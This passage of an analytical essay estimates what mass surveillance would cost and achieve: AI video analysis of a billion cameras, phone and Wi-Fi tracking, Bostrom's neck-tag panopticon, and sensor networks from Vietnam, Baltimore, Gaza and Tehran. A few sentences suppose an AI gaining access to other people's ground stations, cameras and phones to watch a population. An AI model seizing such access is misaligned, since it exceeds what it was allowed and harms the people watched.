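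Cameras on the ground can usually send their data through cables, so the cost of analysis matters more for them. Google's 2025 price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models that can interpret video, was 10 cents per million tokens, the small units in which a model reads its input. One frame of video counted as 258 tokens. A camera that sends one frame every second would use about 22 million tokens a day, which would cost $2.23, or about $814 a year. Analysing the video from a billion cameras would cost $814 billion a year, not counting any text the model writes.

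The electricity can be estimated separately. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 needs roughly 8 trillion arithmetic operations to read one frame. An H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, might manage 400 trillion operations a second in practice, enough to read one frame a second from each of about 50 cameras. With its share of the server and cooling, the chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, or 30 watts per camera. A billion cameras would need 20 million chips and 30 gigawatts, a little under 1 percent of the world's electricity. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $350 per camera each year, which roughly matches Google's price. Newer chips and models should be more efficient.

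These small models can describe a street scene but may be unable to infer what the people in it are planning. A top model at $5 per million tokens would cost 50 times as much, or about $41,000 per camera each year. For a billion cameras, that is $41 trillion a year, more than a third of the world's annual economic output.

Almost nobody would run a surveillance system this way, because most frames show an empty corridor or the same parked cars. Checking the video in stages takes less computing. Suppose each camera first checks whether anything has moved, which takes almost no computing, and passes on 10 percent of frames. A small object detector then looks for people and vehicles, using about a thousandth of the computing the small vision model needs, and passes on 10 percent of what it receives. The small vision model analyses these frames and sends the most interesting 1 percent to the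 top model.

| Method | Cost per camera per year | Cost for a billion cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Top model reads every frame | $41,000 | $41 trillion |
| Small vision model reads every frame | $814 | $814 billion |
| Filters, then the small model, then the top model | $12 | $12 billion |

The whole system would cost $12 billion a year, which a large state could pay, and a system with a million cameras would cost only $12 million a year. The cost depends heavily on how many frames the filters let through. In a busy station something is always moving, so the motion check doesn't reduce the cost there.

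Filters also miss things, and the misses add up. If each of the three stages before the top model keeps 95 percent of the frames that matter, only 86 percent reach it, and the model cannot recover the other 14 percent, however capable it is. A person who stays in view for a minute gives the filters many chances, but a filter that fails on one frame because the person is in deep shadow will probably fail on the next. The filters must also be set to detect the right thing. They can easily pick out a man climbing a fence, but two people quietly planning a protest look like any other two people talking.

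The same small model could read the satellite pictures. A picture of all the land on Earth, cut into tiles of about 900 by 900 pixels, makes roughly 2 billion tiles. Reading them every ten minutes would take about 70,000 of the H100 chips and 100 megawatts of power, which is less power than some single AI data centres use. At Google's price it would cost about $2.8 billion a year. Reading a picture every second would multiply the chips, power and cost by 600, bringing the power to about 60 gigawatts.

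### Where more intelligence would help

A more capable AI could save the most energy in analysis. It could train small models to do work that now needs large ones, design better filters, and choose which doubtful frames to analyse again. If it cut the arithmetic for each frame tenfold, analysing frames from the billion cameras would take 3 gigawatts instead of 30, even without filters. What it could conclude would still depend on the information in the frames.

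The AI could also reduce the amount of data that has to travel. Most of a new picture of a desert is predictable from the last one, so a satellite could send only the differences. If 1 percent of the tiles had changed in a way that mattered, sending the ten-minute picture would take 28 gigabits a second instead of 2.8 terabits, which a single laser link could easily carry. Ordinary software does this poorly because shadows and viewing angles change between pictures. An AI that could predict those changes would have to send only what it failed to predict, such as a new tyre track. Some data hardly need compressing. A position report from a wearable tag, for example, takes perhaps a few hundred bits.

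Better software does less for the link itself. Modern error-correcting codes already need only about 26 percent more power than Shannon's limit requires, and a perfect code would raise the capacity of the 6.7-gigabit link described above by about 5 percent. But engineers do not always use everything their hardware can do. The Aerospace Information Research Institute doubled the Chinese satellite's rate from 60 to 120 gigabits a second by changing only its software while it was in orbit. An AI might find many such gains, up to the limit of each link's equipment.

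Beyond that point, the observer needs more lasers, ground stations, chips and power plants. Some of this equipment already exists. Starlink, for example, reports more than 1,500 ground antennas in the United States alone. An AI that gained access to existing equipment would not have to wait for anyone to build more, but it would still have only the pictures that other people's cameras had taken.

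## Cameras, phones and wearable tags

In most cities, people have already bought and installed the sensors a watcher would want, and they pay for the electricity and data links. This is the best argument against the limits described so far. Building 4.9 million camera satellites would take a vast new industry, but an AI could follow a commuter using the phone in her pocket and the cameras on her street. It would need only access to these devices, which could come through a government order, a sale by a company or a hack.

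These devices are also close to the people they record. Light and sound from a small source weaken with the square of the distance. A sensor 1 m away therefore receives 250 billion times as much light as a satellite sensor with the same collecting area 500 km up, and no improvement in satellite design could make up that difference.

### How many devices there are, and where

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, estimated in 2023 that 4.3 billion people, or 54 percent of the world's population, owned a smartphone. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, an Associated Press investigation (Kang and Mednick, 2026), reports that analysts put the number of security cameras at more than one billion, three times as many as a decade ago. Owners add hundreds of millions more cameras every year.

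Cameras and phones are spread very unevenly across the world. The research firm IHS Markit forecast in 2019 that China would soon have just over half of the world's security cameras. The GSMA reported that only about 27 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa used mobile internet in 2023, and that about 350 million people worldwide had no mobile broadband coverage where they lived.

A billion cameras that each covered 1,000 square metres, about the area of four tennis courts, would together cover a million square kilometres, or 0.7 percent of the world's land. The true figure must be lower, because many cameras are indoors or cover the same ground as others. But people spend most of their time on a small part of that land, so cameras can record much of a city's daily life and almost nothing in a forest or on a farm track.

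Outsiders also can't use every installed camera. The security engineer Paul Marrapese told Kang and Mednick that a scan in 2026 had found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds, in almost every country. That is about 0.3 percent of all cameras. A skilled attacker could get into many more, and a government can demand the footage, but some cameras record only to a disk on site.

### What a phone reveals

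A phone's position can come from several sources, which differ in accuracy and fail in different places:

| Source | Typical error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The mast in use | 100 m in a city, 10 km or more in the country | Coarse where masts are far apart |
| Signal timing on a 4G network | Distance from the mast in steps of 78 m | One mast gives no exact direction |
| Satellite navigation | About 5 m under open sky | Roofs and tall buildings block or reflect the signals |
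| Nearby Wi-Fi routers | Roughly 10 to 50 m | Someone must have mapped the routers |

A mobile operator can tell roughly where a phone is whenever it makes a call or uses data, because the operator knows which mast is handling the connection. With satellite navigation, the phone calculates its own position. It measures when signals arrive from at least four satellites, then solves for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 10 nanoseconds makes a measured distance wrong by 3 m. The satellites only transmit, so a watcher can learn this position only if the phone passes it on.

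Phones also contain motion sensors, which can distinguish walking from driving and fill short gaps in the position record, though the position error grows fast. A constant error in measured acceleration produces a position error of half the acceleration error times the square of the time. If the sensor is wrong by 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Many phones also have a pressure sensor, which can register a change of floor because air pressure drops by about 0.4 millibars for every storey climbed.

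A phone's microphone can pick up conversation across a room, though speech arrives at 8 m with a sixty-fourth of its energy at 1 m, and a pocket muffles it further. The camera is useless in a pocket. Filming continuously and sending the video might draw 3 watts, which would empty a typical phone battery in about five hours, and the owner would probably notice. Recording position and speech takes much less power and data, and a secret police force would usually want these most. Even a position record with no name attached can identify the phone's owner, since few people share both a home and a workplace.

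The owner can switch the phone off, leave it at home or lend it to someone else. Most people find this difficult because they need the phone for work, payments and keeping in touch with family. Someone with a strong reason to hide can keep it up for months.

### Recognising people by Wi-Fi

People who leave their phones at home may still be identifiable from the way they disturb Wi-Fi signals. These signals bounce off walls, furniture and people on their way from a router to a laptop, and the reflections add up at the receiver. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is 6 cm, so moving a leg by 3 cm can change the length of a reflection's path by a whole wavelength. People differ in size, shape and gait, so each walker disturbs the signals in a slightly different way.

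Many routers use beamforming, which means they time the transmissions from several antennas so that the waves reinforce each other at the receiving device. To do this, the router needs regular reports from the device on how the signals arrived. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) points out that devices send these reports unencrypted under two widely used Wi-Fi standards, and that the reports can contain enough detail to identify and locate users.

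In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) tested how well such reports could identify people. They recorded 197 volunteers, the largest group in any such study, from different perspectives as they walked in different styles. According to Tom's Hardware, a machine-learning model identified the volunteers with up to 99.5 percent accuracy, using ordinary routers, while they carried no devices. Todt told Physics World that the trained model needs only a few seconds to identify someone.

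Earlier methods used more detailed measurements of the radio channel, which usually require modified equipment. *WhoFi* (2025), from Sapienza University in Rome, is one example. CyberInsider reports that the paper's best model ranked the right person first 95.5 percent of the time on NTU-Fi, a public set of recordings. That set contains only 14 people, who took short walks in a test area wearing a T-shirt, a coat, or a coat and a backpack.

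These accuracies are for choosing among people the model has already learned to recognise, but most passers-by in a street would be strangers to it. If a station has 100,000 visitors a day, one of whom is wanted, and the system wrongly matches 0.5 percent of the others to that person, it would raise about 500 false alarms for one real match. Singling out one person among 197 takes 7.6 bits of information, compared with 33 bits for one among 8.2 billion.

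Reflections from people weaken with the fourth power of distance, as radar echoes do, so a person who moves from 3 m to 12 m away from both devices returns a signal 256 times weaker. A thick concrete wall can remove more than 99 percent of a 5-gigahertz signal. Accuracy is also likely to fall when several people walk together, because their reflections mix, or when someone moves the furniture or the router, because the model has learned signal patterns that depend on the room as well as the person walking.

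Wi-Fi sensing is therefore more useful as a supplement to other evidence. If phone records and cameras have narrowed the candidates to 200 employees of one office, a router might supply the remaining information needed to identify the person. Strufe said in Critical Comms' *Wi-Fi routers turned into surveillance devices* that switching off one's own phone would not prevent this, since other people's active devices are enough. Morsbach conceded in the same article that spies and criminals have easier methods today, such as street cameras and video doorbells.

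### The traffic cameras of Tehran

Israel appears to have used street cameras in this way against Iran's leaders. On 28 February 2026, a joint American and Israeli air strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in Tehran. Days later, *Inside the Plan to Kill Ali Khamenei* (Srivastava, 2026), in the Financial Times, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras years earlier and had been sending their images to servers in Israel.

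Two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, also told Kang and Mednick that hacked cameras had contributed, among other intelligence. At least one camera pointed at a spot where people parked near the leadership compound. The person briefed on the operation added that algorithms had helped to work out people's addresses, their routes to work and whom they protected. In NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), a senior Israeli defence official, also anonymous, said that the hacked cameras had enabled the warplanes to locate Khamenei.

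Some of this is well supported. Iranian opposition groups had published footage from hacked cameras before, and in September 2025 a senior member of Iran's parliament said publicly that Israel controlled all the cameras at the country's intersections. The claim that the cameras played some part in the killing rests on anonymous sources who spoke to three news organisations, and some of those sources may be the same people. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press. The claim that Israel had access to nearly all the cameras is weaker, and NPR said it had not confirmed the Financial Times' account of how Israel combined the footage with billions of other data points. Officials may have a motive to credit the cameras, because doing so draws attention away from informants.

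There seem to have been informants. Berman writes in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* that the Financial Times also reported that the CIA had a human source on Khamenei. The Week (2026) also mentions access to mobile phone networks, and Hvylya describes the cameras as one of hundreds of streams of intelligence. No public evidence shows whether the operation would have failed without any one of these sources.

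The sources describe successful targeted surveillance, which did not require knowing where everyone else in Tehran was. The watchers had one main target, an 86-year-old man with a known office on a known street. They had years to learn the habits of his guards, who drove to work and parked like other employees. They then had to find out where he would be on one morning. Kang and Mednick report that the planners had been preparing the attack for months and brought it forward when they learned that he and his top officials would be in the compound.

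AI probably helped most with the volume of footage. Analysts used to need weeks or months to search so much video for a person or a car, and software can now do it in real time. A more capable AI might have learned the guards' routines sooner or needed fewer cameras, but Iran itself had installed the tens of thousands of cameras in response to protests.

Other states and armed groups have done the same on a smaller scale. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* lists Hamas before its October 2023 attack, Russia in Ukraine and Iran in Israel. Hackers broke into more than 250 Israeli cameras in the year to April 2026, some near strategic sites, NEWSru.co.il reported in October 2026. Russia's security services reacted to Khamenei's death by switching off a camera system meant to protect their own leaders, according to a Financial Times report carried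 by NEWSru.co.il (2026).

### A target without a phone

The same intelligence services then began to look for Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba. Axios' *The Mojtaba mystery* (2026) describes the CIA and Mossad waiting in March to see whether he would give the traditional new year's address. He issued only a written statement. In late August, six months after the strike, Iranians had still neither seen nor heard him, according to *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026).

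Ynet, citing The Times of London, reports that he had apparently not used a phone or laptop for more than 150 days and was staying in a bunker. The agencies had to rely on spies and leaks. A former Mossad official thought he would be communicating through notes passed along several layers of couriers. NDTV reports that American officials gave CBS News a similar account and said even senior Iranian officials did not know where he was.

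This evidence is incomplete, because some intelligence officers believe he died in or soon after the February strike, and an agency that had found him might keep it secret. But if the accounts are right, a wounded man in a country full of hacked cameras stayed hidden for months from two of the world's most capable intelligence services by giving up the devices and routines that had exposed his father.

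He also gave up much of his ability to govern. An American official said in May that all the information reaching him was out of date and that his replies came slowly (India TV, 2026). Most people could not live like this, and an ordinary dissident has no bunker or staff of couriers. His case is therefore of little use for judging how well a state could watch its own population.

### A tag on every neck

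People can leave their phones at home, but a state could force everyone to wear a sensor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a scheme, the "High-tech Panopticon", in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He was considering what a society could do if someone discovered an easy way for individuals to destroy cities. If even one person in a million would do so regardless of punishment, police would have to stop every such person beforehand.

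Everyone in this scheme wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to data centres, where AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the AI finds something suspicious, it passes the feed to an officer, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

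If tags were compulsory, a tag that stopped transmitting would be a reason to send an officer, whereas switching off a phone only ends a record. This works only where the state has a complete list of people and can reach them quickly. The tag would also have to run all day, which at 2 watts for 16 waking hours would take 32 watt-hours, about twice the capacity of a phone battery.

### What $140 a year would buy

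Bostrom wrote that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, though he did not estimate what the scheme would cost. Whether the 1 percent figure is right depends on how one measures GDP. Market exchange rates convert each country's output into dollars at the price of its currency. Purchasing power parity adjusts for local prices, which raises the figures for poorer countries, where rent and labour are cheap.

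| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.7 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Cost at $140 each | $1.08 trillion | $1.15 trillion |
| World GDP, market rates | about $87 trillion | about $117 trillion |
| Share at market rates | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| World GDP, purchasing power parity | about $135 trillion | about $207 trillion |
| Share at purchasing power parity | 0.8% | 0.6% |

In 2019 the claim was true only at purchasing power parity. By 2025 it was just about true at market rates too, but inflation had raised the cost from $140 to roughly $175, which brings the share of output at market rates back to 1.2 percent. Market rates are the better measure for the chips and cameras, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing power parity is better for the officers' wages. Either way, the order of magnitude is right, and a rich state could afford the tag. In a country with an annual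 output of $1,000 per person, the same tag would cost 14 percent of that output.

It is harder to say whether $140 would be enough. Filtering a fixed camera's video in stages costs about $12 a year at 2025 prices, but the motion check saves nothing when a walking person wears the camera. Without that check, the same filters cost about $123 a year per lens, and the tag has several lenses. If the price of analysis fell tenfold, four lenses would cost about $49 a year, which would leave enough for a $100 tag replaced every two years.

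The cost of the officers depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags each person once a month and an officer needs five minutes to check. For 8.2 billion people, that would take about 4.6 million officers, or $11 per wearer at $20,000 an officer. One false alarm per person a day would take about 140 million officers and cost about $340 per wearer. At one frame a second, one false alarm a month means one mistake in 2.6 million frames, so the AI's accuracy could determine whether the scheme is affordable or impossible.

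### The data from eight billion tags

Sending the video is a bigger problem than it appears from the cost of a single tag. At 1 megabit a second each, enough for modest video, 8.2 billion tags would produce 8.2 petabits a second, about 14 times the capacity of the Starlink network at the end of 2025. Over a year that would come to about 32 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), between four and five times the roughly 7 zettabytes that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated for all fixed and mobile broadband traffic in 2024. Each tag would send 3.9 terabytes a year, which would cost about $390 at ten cents a gigabyte, a cheap rate for mobile data.

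Storage is manageable if the state deletes most of the recordings. At $20 a terabyte, the disks needed to keep a year of video would cost about $650 billion, but keeping only the latest week would cost about $12 billion.

Monitoring only what people say would take far less data. People speak about 16,000 words a day on average, or about 100 kilobytes of text. If every tag or phone transcribed its owner's speech and sent only the words, the world's speech would total about 73 gigabits a second. A single laser link like the one on NASA's TBIRD satellite could carry that. The transcripts would leave out gestures, faces and anything done in silence, so they would be more useful to a government for finding dissidents than for finding someone who is building a bomb without talking about it.

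### Objections to the panopticon

Bostrom argued that protection against catastrophe is a considerable reason in favour of such surveillance. He thought its strength depends on how likely it is that a civilisation-destroying invention exists. He also wrote that the system could help despots survive rebellions, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unconventional. He left open whether, on balance, it should be built.

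In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes seriously the danger that some inventions could make destruction near-inevitable without drastic new policing, but he questions how the choice is framed. He calls the opposite assumption, that inventions are extremely unlikely to do this, the Friendly World Hypothesis. People who hold it will reach very different conclusions about how to govern the world. If the danger is real, Nielsen wants a response that keeps most of the benefits of liberal values and institutions, and he proposes looking for forms of surveillance that are "provably beneficial".

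The Tehran case raises a more practical objection. Conor Healy of IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, told Kang and Mednick that the systems authoritarian states build to secure their rule may expose their leaders to assassins. A network of tags would carry the same risk on a much larger scale. The leaders' guards and drivers would wear tags too, and anyone who broke into the system would get the whole country's movements and conversations without building any sensors.

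## What purpose-built sensor networks achieved

In a jungle or along a guarded border, a watcher may find few phones or cameras to hack and will have to install its own sensors. The number needed to cover an area of land comes from the same division as for hydrophones in the ocean:

number of sensors ≈ area ÷ (π × detection range²)

Halving a sensor's range quadruples the number needed to cover an area. Batteries also run down, so the number the watcher must buy each year is the number needed divided by a sensor's lifetime in years. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official US Air Force history, gives ranges and prices for American sensors of about 1972. The table applies them to 10,000 square kilometres, about the size of Lebanon, and assumes that each sensor lasts 60 days.

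| Sensor | Range | Sensors in place | Sensors per year | Cost per year (1972 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone, for trucks | up to 1 km | 3,200 | 19,400 | $28 million |
| Ground vibration, for people walking in the open | 50 m | 1.3 million | 7.7 million | $4.8 billion |
| Ground vibration, for people walking in rainforest | 30 m | 3.5 million | 21.5 million | $13 billion |

Watching a path takes far fewer sensors than watching a whole area, provided the watcher knows the route in advance. Sensors with a 30 m range can be placed every 60 m, so 100 km of path needs about 1,700. A few sensors at a mountain pass can count everyone who walks through it.

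### Smart dust

In 1997, Kristofer Pister of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed "smart dust", sensing devices small and cheap enough to scatter in huge numbers. Each would be about a cubic millimetre in volume and hold a sensor, a computer, a power supply and a means of communication.

A lithium battery of that size stores roughly 1 joule, which supplies 32 nanowatts for a year. That is enough to run a sound detector that engineers at the University of Michigan have built, which uses 12 nanowatts. Transmitting takes far more power, and a radio that draws 1 milliwatt would empty the battery in 17 minutes.

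The antenna is also too small. Antennas work best when they are at least a quarter of a wavelength long, which is 8 cm at 900 megahertz, a common frequency for small radios. A 1 mm antenna would waste nearly all its power as heat at that frequency. It would suit 75 gigahertz, but leaves and walls block most of a 75 gigahertz signal.

Working devices show the same trade-off between size and reach:

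| Device | Size | Power | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan temperature sensor, 2018 | 0.3 mm cube | 16 nanowatts, from a lamp shining on it | Signals by light to a receiver close by |
| Michigan radio sensor, 2017 | 3 mm cube | Tiny battery | About 20 m indoors |
| University of Washington wind-borne sensor, 2022 | A few centimetres across, 30 milligrams | Solar cells, so daytime only | About 60 m, by reflecting another transmitter's signal |

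Suppose an AI designed a grain that could detect a walking person 20 m away, lasted a year and cost $1. Covering the 10,000 square kilometres would take 8 million grains and cost $8 million a year, less than a thousandth of the 1972 figure for rainforest. No law of physics clearly rules this out. But with a radio range of 20 m, a message would need 5,000 hops to travel 100 km, and the grains nearest the receiver would soon drain their batteries relaying messages from the others. The watcher would need to place many larger receivers among the grains or fly aircraft overhead to collect the data.

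### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of jungle roads and paths in Laos. In 1966, a group of American scientists known as the Jasons advised the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to plant sensors along the trail and bomb whatever they detected. The sensor system, Igloo White, operated from late 1967 until the end of 1972, and its surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion. Nalty puts the running costs at about $200 million a year in one chapter and at least $2 billion in total in another.

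Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the network worked. Aircraft dropped sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive the fall. Some microphones caught in the treetops by their parachutes, while vibration sensors buried themselves, leaving only an antenna disguised as weeds above ground. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers calculated each convoy's speed and direction. A convoy that took a minute to pass between two sensors 400 m apart was moving at 24 km an hour and would be 2 km further on in five minutes, about how soon bombers could arrive in good conditions.

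The magazine counts some 20,000 sensors, but Nalty reports little more than 800 acoustic and vibration sensors in the field during the 1970–71 dry season. Replacement probably explains most of the difference. If each sensor lasted 60 days, keeping 800 working for four years would take about 19,500.

The sensors detected tens of thousands of trucks, but they also often picked up thunder, rain and frogs. In a 1971 test, a device that detected the electrical noise of petrol engines agreed with neighbouring sensors about 80 percent of the time. It could not detect diesel engines, and lightning set it off.

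The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. General William Momyer, who had commanded the air campaign until 1968, later said that the claims were at times twice North Vietnam's entire stock of trucks. During the 1969–70 season, jets photographed the previous night's wrecks each morning, and in the first six weeks the photographs confirmed only 7 of 103 reported kills. Some of the unconfirmed kills may have been real, because pilots often reported the wrong position and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle. Gunship crews claimed the most trucks, but film from their aircraft confirmed at most half of the hits they reported, and a truck could survive a hit.

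The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the pilots' claims by 75 percent, which would reduce the claimed 46,000 trucks to 11,500. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls this discount arbitrary and cites the historian Eduard Mark, who found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. But North Vietnam was also preparing an invasion, and Nalty thinks the large truck orders of 1971 were more likely meant for that than to replace destroyed trucks.

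Estimates of how much cargo got through disagree even more, and after investing $2 billion the United States still did not know how well its bombing was working. The Air Force first reported that 12 percent of the cargo entering Laos in the 1970–71 season reached South Vietnam. Momyer later put it at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Pentagon, concluded that more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail arrived.

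The North Vietnamese adapted quickly. They noticed that aircraft dropping sensors dived at a shallower angle than bombers, so they knew roughly where to search. They destroyed some sensors, drove animals past others and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool chemical detectors. They moved supplies by river and pipeline, and sent convoys out in the late afternoon, after the daytime aircraft had left and before the gunships arrived. By January 1973, trucks could drive the length of the trail under a canopy of vines, branches and potted plants, coming into the open only to cross rivers.

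The North Vietnamese also built new roads faster than the Americans could find them. Their network of roads and trails may eventually have reached 19,000 km. Detecting a walking soldier anywhere along it would have taken about 320,000 sensors, roughly 400 times as many as were in place in 1970–71. In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after coming all the way down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, concluded that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about.

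The same equipment worked much better at Khe Sanh, where besieged U.S. Marines used it in early 1968 to track the troops around their base. The sensors had to cover only the approaches to that one base, and the defenders could fire immediately.

A capable AI could have distinguished the sound of frogs from footsteps and noticed when convoys passed one string of sensors but never reached the next, suggesting an unmapped turning. It could also have estimated damage more accurately by listening for trucks driving away after each attack. But it could not have heard trucks on a road without sensors, and many of the bombs were ill-suited to destroying trucks. Small bomblets often punctured tyres and radiators without setting the truck on fire.

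### Baltimore from the air

From May to October 2020, police in Baltimore recorded the city's streets from small Cessna planes carrying arrays of cameras, to help investigate murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. The planes flew for up to 11 hours a day, at a cost of about $3.7 million, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. Police planned to record up to 90 percent of the city, or about 214 square kilometres. That is more than five times the area ARGUS-IS covered, though in much less detail.

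The cameras took a picture every second, and each person appeared only as a blurred dot. An analyst would find the dot at a crime scene and follow it forwards and backwards in time until it passed a street camera or number-plate reader that could identify the person or car.

The planes had flown more than 700 hours by about the halfway point. The police department's own *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* counted 778 target crimes from May to July, and iNFOnews' *Baltimore Police releases report on aerial surveillance test* gives the numbers that remained at each later stage:

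| Stage | Crimes |
|---|---|
| All target crimes | 778 |
| During flight hours | 181 |
| In an area the planes were recording | 96 |
| Images analysed | 81 |
| Provisionally closed with an arrest | 17 |

Police made arrests in 21 percent of the analysed cases and 16 percent of the others. With only 81 analysed cases, chance could easily produce a gap that size. Some of the 17 arrests in the analysed cases would have happened without the planes.

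A preliminary independent evaluation by the research organisation RAND (2021) found a clearer benefit in harder cases, those that police had not solved within a day. The clearance rate for these crimes was 7 percentage points higher when police had aerial evidence, a statistically significant difference. RAND estimated that the trial may have helped solve 11 additional crimes, which works out at about $336,000 each. It drew no conclusion about the programme's overall effect, partly because criminals might have started operating at night instead.

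Better analysis could have helped the police only a little, because the planes photographed only 96 of the 778 crimes, or 12 percent. The planes flew only by day, bad weather and mechanical faults grounded them in some weeks, and the police started with one plane and added a second nearly two months later. More planes and cameras that worked in the dark would have helped much more than an AI.

An AI could have learned far more about everyone else in the pictures. Human analysts had time to follow only a few dots, but software could have followed every car to where it parked at night. Even with human analysts, the trial went further than its organisers had advertised. 1619 Education reports that the police admitted in court to tracking one vehicle on several days, although they described each track as short-term. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that the programme violated the constitutional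 protection against unreasonable searches. Arnold Ventures (2021), the charity that paid for the trial, had already decided not to invest further.

### The barrier around Gaza

Israel completed a new barrier around Gaza in December 2021, at a cost of about 3.5 billion shekels ($1.1 billion). An underground wall contained sensors to detect tunnelling, and above ground a 6 m fence carried cameras and radar, with remote-controlled guns nearby. According to Ynet, the army's inquiry found that the barrier forced Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, to plan an invasion that did not depend on tunnels.

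That invasion began at 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023. About 5,500 attackers entered Israel, most of them through 114 breaches in the fence, according to army findings reported by JNS. Hamas also launched 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. Some drones dropped explosives on cameras, guns and the communication masts that linked them to their operators. Losing a mast could disable many devices at once, so Hamas could leave the operators with little idea of what was happening without destroying every sensor.

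Israel's intelligence services had collected a lot of evidence before the invasion. In 2022 they obtained Hamas's invasion plan, which they called "Jericho Wall". Soldiers who watched the border cameras had reported fighters rehearsing attacks. The night before the invasion, Hamas members in Gaza activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. The army responded to the overnight intelligence only by sending drones to look, according to Middle East Eye. The offices of the prime minister and defence minister received reports, but aides did not wake either man.

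An army panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 earlier inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials. The journalist Yaakov Lappin reports that it identified six main causes, led by failures of intelligence, planning and operations. The army had misjudged Hamas and not engaged seriously with the Jericho Wall plan. Hamas had encouraged this misjudgment by staying out of smaller conflicts in 2022 and 2023.

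To see how much this misjudgement could matter, suppose the night's warning signs always precede an invasion but also appear on two harmless nights a year, during exercises. An officer who expects an invasion once a century should put the chance of one that morning at about 0.5 percent. An officer who takes the captured plan seriously and expects an invasion once every five years should put it at 9 percent, more than enough to justify waking the prime minister and moving troops.

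The army also had too few soldiers nearby. Its inquiry found that commanders had reduced troop numbers along the border because they were confident in the barrier. They had expected the fence and intelligence services to give them time to prepare, but All Israel News reports that Israel had built the fence to hold back riots. On the day of the attack, the division guarding Gaza was unable to fight as a unit for about 10 hours.

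These findings come mostly from the army's investigations of itself. The Turgeman panel also found serious errors in the first round of those investigations, according to All Israel News' *IDF's internal investigation finds major failures in military's preparedness*. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, conducted its own inquiry and partly blamed government policy. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office replied that the head of Shin Bet should have woken him, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In June 2026, Israel's High Court stopped the state comptroller's audit of the Gaza border defences, according to the news site Walla. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, as reported by Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

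Better interpretation could have made more difference here than in the other two networks. A capable AI could have compared the captured plan with every rehearsal on camera and noticed how closely they matched. It might not have needed to be superintelligent, since some human analysts had already raised the alarm. But Hamas's restraint might have misled the AI too, and senior officers who had dismissed their own analysts might also have dismissed the AI's warnings. If they had believed a warning at 3 a.m., they would have had about three and a half hours to move soldiers to the fence.

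## What intelligence can infer from incomplete data

With better analysis, Israel could have learned more about the coming invasion from Gaza without adding any sensors. How much more a very capable AI could infer from any set of records depends on what the records contain and what the AI already knows.

### Processing cannot add information

Suppose a truck is parked in one of eight sheds, and a blurred picture shows only that it is in one of the four northern ones. Information theory measures what the picture reveals in bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Finding the truck takes three bits, and the picture supplies one. By the data processing inequality, no program can use the picture alone to narrow the search to fewer than four sheds. In general, if X is the state of the world, Y is a record of it, and Z is anything that a computer or a person works out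 from Y alone, then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the number of bits that Y provides about X.

The rule covers only conclusions drawn from Y alone. Suppose the analyst also has a rental contract showing that the truck's owner uses two of the eight sheds, one in the north and one in the south. The contract supplies two bits and the picture supplies the third, so together they identify the shed, which neither could do alone. An AI that had read every contract, vehicle manual and timetable could do this with far more pictures than a human analyst could.

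People also seldom extract everything a record contains. Millions of people could see the launch-pad picture that President Trump tweeted, but only a few enthusiasts used it to identify the satellite that had taken it.

It can be hard to tell in advance what a record contains. Sound sampled 100 times a second can represent frequencies only up to 50 hertz, while telephone speech lies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. The blogger billjackson7 uses this example in *Interface bound agents #3* to argue that no AI could make out the words, which is right if a filter removes the higher frequencies before sampling. Without a filter, they fold down into the recording in scrambled form. In 2014, the security researchers Yan Michalevsky, Dan Boneh and Gabi Nakibly used a phone's rotation sensor, sampled 200 times a second, to recognise spoken digits. Their software was right about 65 percent of the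 time for a speaker whose voice it had learned, compared with about 9 percent for guessing.

### Three frames of a falling apple

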